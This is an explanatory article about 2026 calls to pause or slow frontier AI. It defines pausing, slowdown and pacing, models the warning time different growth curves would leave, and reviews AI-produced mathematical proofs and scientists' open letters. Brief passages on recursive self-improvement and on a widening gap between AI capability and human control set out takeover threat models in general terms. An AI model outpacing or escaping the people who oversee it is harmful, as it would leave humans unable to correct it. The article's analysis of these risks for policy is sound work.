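# Calls by mathematicians and scientists to slow AI, and the case against a pause

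## What slowdown, pause and nonlinear progress mean

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how fast companies build, release or deploy more capable systems. Most are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies train with very large amounts of computing power. In 2026 such proposals gained support from mathematicians and the heads of some of these companies. In September, after OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 42 mathematicians from the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, wrote to its president expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. That month Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for an industry-wide effort to "slow the pace", and Sam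 Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax".

Other opponents object that slowing would keep powerful tools from most people, that progress is more gradual than it looks, or that nobody could enforce a pause. People on both sides use "pause", "slow" and "nonlinear" in several senses, so these words need defining before the arguments can be weighed.

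### What people want to slow, and by how much

Limits can apply to training more capable models, releasing them, or using them. OpenAI limited training in 2026 when it slowed parts of its model development and paused certain internal runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*. When a company limits release, it continues training but keeps the resulting model from most customers. OpenAI chose a limited release for GPT-6 Astra because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model for similar reasons, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Lawmakers can limit how AI is used, whatever models exist. The Bulwark, a US political publication, suggested that the law could require some work to be done by humans and not machines, much as it already regulates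 pesticides.

Whether a slowdown limits training, release or use affects both its benefits and its drawbacks. A ban on release does little for someone who fears that AI systems will soon design their own successors, because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own laboratory. Someone who fears sudden mass unemployment could support limits on use but not on training. The objection that slowing AI deprives people of tools applies most directly to limits on release and use, since a limit on training postpones better models but leaves today's on sale.

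Requests also differ in strength. A **pause** is a halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place (JawaPos, *Peneliti Anthropic Keluar dari Perusahaan, Sebut Risiko AI Musnahkan Manusia*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a petition for a narrower halt that would cover only superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

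A **slowdown** means deliberately making frontier models improve more slowly, without stopping their progress. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for one in July 2026. Its researchers accept that superintelligence will come but want to delay it to 2040 by stretching out the research timeline, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The mildest request is for the ability to slow AI development later, which a government could grant in full without slowing anything. In July 2026, about 1,400 AI researchers signed a letter asking the US government to build technical and governance tools for regulating the pace of frontier development, JawaPos reported. The position of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, falls somewhere between that request and a call for a slowdown. He wrote that developers could "slow down future development as needed", and that he hoped voluntary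 slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had a shared set of safety standards, according to The Straits Times.

Company staff and leaders took up the word **pacing** in 2026, in phrases such as Altman's "pace the frontier". It means an agreed and verified limit on the speed of frontier development. Amodei's call, for example, included common safety standards and outside monitors. A company that quietly trains fewer models this year is slowing down but not pacing in this sense, because its rivals have agreed to nothing and nobody can verify what it does.

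Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions, so two people who both support "a pause" may want quite different laws. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes pacing as deliberately slowing or pausing progress, which combines two separate requests. Mint's opinion piece *Data-centre slowdown* uses "pause" to mean time to introduce the technology more deliberately, without stopping its development or use.

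### Four shapes of progress

How much any of these measures would achieve depends partly on the path that progress takes. Suppose that a single score measured the capability of the best AI model, and that today's score were 25. No such score exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that current systems are good at some difficult tasks and bad at easier ones. All the numbers below are invented, only to show how the possible paths differ.

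With a constant gain of, say, 5 points a year, the score rises from 25 to 30, then 35, then 40. People call this path linear because its graph is a straight line.

With constant doubling, the score grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles yearly, it runs 25, 50, 100, 200. People tend to misjudge exponential growth because the early steps are small. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that it later looks explosive because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. The step from 100 to 200, for example, adds 100 points, which equals the entire score up to then.

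Doublings may also get shorter. Suppose the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The score reaches 50 after twelve months, 100 after eighteen and 200 after twenty-one. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24, the score would pass every finite number within two years. No physical process can do that, so some limit must slow the growth first. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (twelve divided by one, two, three, four), they still keep shortening, but their sum grows without bound, so the score never becomes infinite. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) calls growth of this general kind "superexponential" and argues that regulators who react slowly are badly suited to it.

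The last shape is a jump at a threshold. The score climbs by 5 a year to 45, and then the next model scores 120 because it has gained a missing ability, and many tasks that depended on that ability become possible at once.

Progress is nonlinear when its yearly gain changes over time. The term covers doubling at a fixed interval, doubling at ever shorter intervals, and a sudden jump. It also covers progress that levels off, though people who worry about speed seldom mean that.

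### Recursive self-improvement

The usual explanation for why doubling times would shorten is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The best-known version of the idea comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on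 building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. His argument does not establish how long each new design would take, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback from automated research could outrun those diminishing returns. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said more cautiously that recursive self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration", in a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

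### How much warning each shape leaves

The Royal Society mathematicians argued that by the time the situation is obvious to the wider public "it may be too late to act", in words that Times Higher Education quoted. Their point is about warning time, the interval between the moment when people notice a danger and the moment when it arrives. Suppose that danger lies at a score of 100 and that the public notices at 50. Starting from 25, the four shapes give these results:

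| Shape | Rule | Public notices (50) | Danger (100) | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | 5 points a year | year 5 | year 15 | 10 years |
| Constant doubling | doubles every year | year 1 | year 2 | 1 year |
| Shortening doublings | 12 months, then 6, then 3 | year 1 | year 1.5 | 6 months |
| Jump | 5 points a year to 45, then 120 | at the jump | at the jump | none |

In all four cases the public is equally alert. What differs is how long the second half of the distance takes.

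If people notice at score *N* and danger begins at score *D*, a constant gain of *g* points a year gives a warning time of (*D* − *N*) / *g*. With a constant doubling time *T*, the warning time is *T* × log₂(*D* / *N*), which depends only on the ratio of the two scores. Under yearly doubling, people must therefore notice at half the score, at 25 instead of 50, to gain one more year of warning. If they notice only at 90, the constant gain still leaves two years, while yearly doubling leaves about eight weeks.

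In the same example, a slowdown and a pause have different effects. Halving the speed of progress doubles the warning time, from ten years to twenty under a constant gain and from one year to two under yearly doubling. A one-year pause that begins when the score reaches 50 adds one year in both cases, and also when the doublings shorten and the warning would otherwise be six months. This assumes that everyone stops and that development later resumes where it left off. Critics of a pause dispute both assumptions. If the score jumps past 50 and 100 in a single step, a pause that waits for the public to notice adds no warning time. It would have to begin earlier, on evidence that most people do not yet find convincing.

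Policymakers must decide when to act on AI without knowing how it will progress. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at current rates, or speed up dramatically.

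Whether a given warning time is long enough depends on how fast safeguards can grow, and on this point the argument for slowing AI does not require nonlinear progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap, *G*, as the capability of AI minus the capability of the people and institutions that control it, measured on the same scale. If AI capability rises faster than control capability, *G* grows even if both rise steadily. If AI gains 5 points a year and control gains 3, the gap is 20 points wider after a decade. According to the paper, a widening gap is not yet a catastrophe, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe still has to explain how the extra capability would cause harm.

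Acceleration makes the problem worse because institutions do not speed up with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might lag behind if AI progress sustained its own acceleration, and that sudden gains would leave less time to put technical safeguards in place.

### Nonlinear does not mean unpredictable

Steady exponential growth is nonlinear, but its curve is among the easiest to extrapolate because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fits one doubling time to data from 2019 to 2025 and extends the curve to 2030. The forecast will fail if the trend breaks.

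Linear progress can be unpredictable. If a coin toss decides whether a score rises by 0 or 10 points each year, the average gain is a constant 5 points a year, but nobody can predict next year's score.

Shortening doublings are also hard to recognize early. In the table above, the yearly doubling and the shortening doublings both go from 25 to 50 in the first year. An observer with only those two readings cannot tell which path progress is following, although the next doubling, to 100, takes twelve months on the first path and six on the second. A jump is even harder to foresee, because the readings before it look like slow and steady progress.

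Writers on AI sometimes mix these ideas. In Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes "nonlinear technical progress" as a possible cause of plateaus, but he argues more broadly that governments should prepare for both plateaus and sudden leaps, which makes his meaning close to "unpredictable". The mathematicians who warned about AI used other words. Ben Green of Oxford, introducing the Royal Society letter in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, wrote that mathematicians should be "very worried about the speed of development" (Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) is by a postdoctoral mathematician in Madrid who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI and had given a talk on the same subject with "exponential" in its title. "Nonlinear" is therefore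 a label for the argument about speed, not a quotation from these scientists.

Supporters of slowing AI rely on different senses of "nonlinear" for different requests. Those who want only the tools to slow it later can accept that progress is a predictable exponential, because a government that knows the curve can prepare and set a date to act. To justify a halt now, before most people see a danger, supporters must argue that progress will jump, that there is serious doubt about which curve it is following, or that even a predictable doubling is too fast for any institution to follow.

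Opponents of a pause who call progress gradual can accept that it is exponential, as long as it is continuous and visible early enough for people to respond. Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles it in one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports the definition, notes that this would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The same review separates the growth of capabilities from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. An opponent can therefore accept that models are improving very quickly and still expect the economy to change slowly, because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. This argument addresses the fear of sudden unemployment much better than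 the fear of what a single model could do inside the company that trained it.

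## What AI systems did in mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI added a top level, Tier 4, to FrontierMath, its test of AI models on research-level mathematics. The best model at launch solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected problem set and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

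The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch's June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, left 43 problems in the tier, and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have lowered the early score, but they explain little of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same error rate as the whole test and no model could score on a flawed problem, about 29 of the original 50 problems would have been sound, and the best model of July 2025 would have solved roughly 9% of them.

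Every FrontierMath problem has an answer its author already knows, but in 2026 AI systems also began to settle open questions.

### Two disproofs, May to July 2026

In mid-May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős found that a square grid does better if its spacing makes many different diagonals exactly one unit long. The count is then about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c*, and the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. In its usual form, the conjecture is that no arrangement does much better than this, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the count stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. Disproving it requires one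 fixed ε and arrangements of ever more points whose counts exceed that bound.

Most mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture because they expected the grid to be essentially the best arrangement, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author. The model's counterexample used algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. The essay treats the disproof as established and says that an expert in that branch would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but that no such expert had a reason to look.

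In July 2026, a few days before the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Claude's counterexample fitted into a tweet. At the congress, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

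### The Navier–Stokes claim

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Forecasters use them to predict the weather, and engineers to design aircraft, as Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, explains. For a fluid that does not compress, they are:

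∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The term (*u*·∇)*u* describes how the flow carries itself along, which can squeeze motion into ever smaller regions. The term νΔ*u* describes internal friction, which spreads the motion out. Nobody knew whether friction in three dimensions always spreads motion out fast enough to keep the flow smooth. If it does not, a flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. One valid example of a blow-up would settle the prize problem. Under the official problem description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the institute, the example may include a smooth outside force.

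OpenAI claimed such an example on 8 September 2026, and 42 mathematicians then wrote to the president of the Royal Society. Smithsonian Magazine describes the example as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. About 10,000 agents, AI programs that work through a task with little supervision, spent 88 hours on the problem, at an estimated cost of $10 million or more in computing and electricity, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The same article says that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) gives mathematicians a larger role, noting that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

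People outside OpenAI were working on the same question. On the day of the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic but did this work in a personal capacity. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

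Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa may also have a claim to credit. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) argued that the success came out of their research programme, and quoted a Clay rule that lets the institute include in an award people whose earlier work was crucial. Their claim affects how much of the result should be credited to AI, but not whether OpenAI's proof is correct.

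OpenAI said it had verified the agents' work in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs that a computer can check step by step. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried.

Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor who had worked on the problem as a graduate student, set aside his other work to check the result. After five days he was "not quite convinced that it's correct", he told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well.’*, although he was sure it contained progress. Brenner also works at Google, which competes with OpenAI, and described himself as biased. He named no error in the interview, so his doubt is weak evidence against the proof and better evidence that even a specialist can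 need more than five days to judge one.

The doubts remained in December. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, says that people had not verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the later Riemann proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* says that mathematicians were more sceptical of OpenAI's solution partly because critics said the company had relied on earlier research more than it had disclosed. Researchers also claimed on 20 November that AI had helped them settle a three-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that, two days later, nobody outside their team had checked the claim.

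### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for one special family of shapes. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

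Referees cannot check this many manuscripts quickly. One referee spending a month on each would need sixty years. So for now, the manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve much more confidence than the others, provided that someone outside OpenAI has confirmed that each Lean file states the theorem its manuscript claims.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex values of *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

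The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √*x* · log *x* / (8π) for all but small values of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many.

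In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a related result in the process. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a full proof. He had made the discovery late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He says he chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations and credits Claude with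 determining how many links the series needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof that a person could read. He said that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. That number may be unreliable, because he later apologised for a joke about it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

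Lean can confirm that a file proves the theorem stated at its top, but people still have to check that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis and rule out hidden assumptions and faults in the checking software. Volunteers did this within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

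In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks he ran with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Older versions of two checkers could not check the file because they did not support one construction in it, so their failure was not evidence of a mistake. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so the certification does not depend on Sutherland alone.

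Alpöge also claimed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the verified theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not the broader classes of functions that the name can include. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of Lean's standard checker on the exported proof was still going on 22 November, although the joint statement already listed that checker among those that had accepted the proof. No check that had finished by then had found an error.

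The Association for Human Mathematics objected before the certification came out. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, and that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it or take responsibility for it. The certification answers much of the doubt about correctness, but not the complaint about understanding. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described the computer as "way pickier than I am" but said he did not yet understand why the theorem is true, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

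The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is little evidence about the proof itself, because the prize rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years to pass after that, and mathematicians to broadly accept it. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before the end of 2028. It took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one it has awarded so far, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In early December, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that it had not decided whether to reward a proof found with AI, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (quoted in Forshaw, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*,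 2026).

### What kind of results these are, and which ones get published

In August, Schneier on Security sorted AI's mathematical successes into two kinds. Some were counterexamples that a model found by searching a very large number of possibilities, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques to problems where experts had not thought to use them, as with the unit distance problem. The authors had not seen an AI develop a substantial new theory to solve a problem, though they warned that this limit might not last.

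The Navier–Stokes claim fits their scheme fairly well, since a blow-up is a counterexample and other researchers had already pioneered the approach. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. It started from Stepanov's idea of 1969, which suggests that it applies a known technique in a new setting, but the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it. Nobody can judge how deep those ideas are until someone understands the argument.

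Companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Howlett reports that AI firms believe mastering mathematics will persuade investors that they are on the way to superintelligence, which gives them reason to favour successes. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical reading of it. Anthropic did publish the failed August attempt, but it had an improved bound to announce with it.

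Selection hides the model's success rate, but it is no reason to doubt the Riemann result, because a correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. Without knowing how many hard problems OpenAI gave its model, nobody can tell whether the 722 manuscripts came from a model that usually succeeds or one that rarely does but tries very often. FrontierMath is more informative about the success rate because Epoch, not the companies, picked the problems.

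### How fast mathematics moved

If both claims hold up, AI models will have solved two Millennium problems in three months, while people solved one in 26 years, according to TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because both solutions used their earlier work. It would also change if a second proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be correct. Two researchers released that conventional, 940-page proof at about the same time as Alpöge's, after twelve years of work, according to Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*.

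Close observers had little warning of Alpöge's proof. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge had his proof about three months later. The rise from 41.6% to 67.2% could not have signaled that a proof was near, because it does not measure the distance to one. The hypothesis requires every zero to lie on the line, and a proof that 99% of them do would still allow infinitely many exceptions.

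A model that improves steadily can still produce sudden results, failing at a hard problem for years and then solving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's ability rises by 5 points a year and that several famous problems require between 60 and 62 points. The model solves none of them for a long time, then all of them within five months. FrontierMath scores can mislead in the same way. If most Tier 4 problems are about equally hard, a modest rise in ability moves the score from near zero to near 100%, after which it can barely rise further. Results came very fast in 2025 and 2026, but this is consistent with either a steady or an accelerating rise in ability.

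Spending accounts for some of the pace, because a company that pays for more agents can get some results sooner without a better model. The Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which equals about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Globes cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for these problems.

Formal proof made fast checking possible, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, where volunteers certified 17 million lines in a day. It is unclear whether sciences that depend on experiments could check results that quickly. Mathematicians have been much slower to understand the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November, but in early December the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Bridson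 expects the road from the announcement to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

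## The public calls and what each one asks for

Mathematicians published three widely signed statements about AI between June and September 2026, and AI company staff published a fourth. The signatories did not call for an immediate halt or slowdown in AI development in any of the four. The best-known open letters of 2023 and 2025 went further.

### Calls before 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected companies to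 stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among their executives.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no measure, so the head of an AI company could sign it and still approve larger training runs.

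In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports that more than 850 public figures signed, including Hinton and Bengio, and AI Safety Newsletter put the total above 50,000. Companies could keep improving any model short of superintelligence, so the petition asks them to give up much less today than the 2023 letter did.

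### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and other scholars discussed the automation of mathematics. A working group of 16 people drafted it over eight months and published it on 2 June 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI announced the unit distance result. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed it, as did the journal Nature in an editorial quoted in Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026).

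The mathematicians' declaration holds that proofs should give both certainty and understanding, that named people should answer for their results, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to check an argument. It also holds that mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and choose their own questions. It argues that AI threatens all of this, often most severely for students and early-career researchers. Models write plausible proofs that are wrong, and they reuse published ideas without citing them. Companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems. The methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a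 year later.

Most of the recommendations concern how people do and publish mathematics. Individual mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for any errors and look for the human work behind a model's output. Professional societies should insist on peer review and oppose training on authors' work without their consent. Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing facilities and consult experts instead of trusting company publicity, advice that appears under the heading "Don't believe the hype". Individual mathematicians should also consider whether protecting these values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". This recommendation applies to the pace of research and does not limit how fast companies train new models.

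Commercial motives were a large part of the authors' concern. One of them, Michael Harris of Columbia University, said that the main AI laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, an essay for his university, that optimists and pessimists alike worry that publicity about AI distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

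The British Fields medallist Timothy Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published in July, he wrote that he was glad it existed and agreed with most of it, but was less sure about several points. One was the principle that credit and responsibility belong to humans. He imagined an AI system finding a problem in the literature and solving it, a computer checking the proof, and a language model explaining it well. No human would have done anything to take credit for, and Gowers was not sure that mathematicians should resist such a future. He pointed out that nobody credits a human with the unit distance solution, and thought this was right.

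Gowers also disagreed about training data. He argued that mathematicians put almost all their papers online for free and are usually delighted when another person learns from them, so anyone who objects when a machine does the same needs a further reason. He suggested that the reason might be fear for traditional mathematical practice, or fear that skill in mathematics will carry over into more dangerous kinds of reasoning. He would welcome it if a flood of AI papers made the present system of peer-reviewed journals unsustainable.

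His post also shows how quickly part of the declaration became outdated. The declaration described the technology as of May 2026 and warned of wrong proofs that look right. By July, Gowers thought this was less of a problem than it had been the previous September, because the best models made fewer things up. He had just used an AI system to turn a complicated paper into a formal proof in Lean without knowing any Lean. The declaration's point about commercial incentives applies to strong models too, since a company can also exaggerate what they do.

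A different complaint came from profbachman in *The Leiden Declaration*, a newsletter essay written while the Riemann hypothesis was still open. The author found it odd that the declaration lists AI's dangers to society without mentioning its wider benefits, and asked what mathematicians should do with a formally verified proof that no human can read, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 10 billion lines long. Alpöge's Lean proof, published in November, made the question practical.

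### Pacing the Frontier

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The request is limited to automated development. The signatories' main concern was AI research done by AI systems, which they said the leading companies believed could be close, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

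The letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause.

Many of the signatories run AI companies. Amodei signed, along with Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Willison also lists Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. By the next day, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves had endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said that same day he had discussed a "need" to slow AI development.

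The company staff who signed the letter could slow their own companies without help from Washington. Their request makes sense if they fear that rivals would overtake a company that slowed alone, which is roughly the problem Tegmark described in 2023. The earlier letter asked competitors to stop together but gave them no way to check on one another. The staff are now asking a government to help create one. This is a more modest request than a pause, but it addresses one reason the earlier letter failed.

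### Two letters in September

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration they had worked out among themselves in about a week. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that they had no time to consult other mathematicians the way the Leiden group had.

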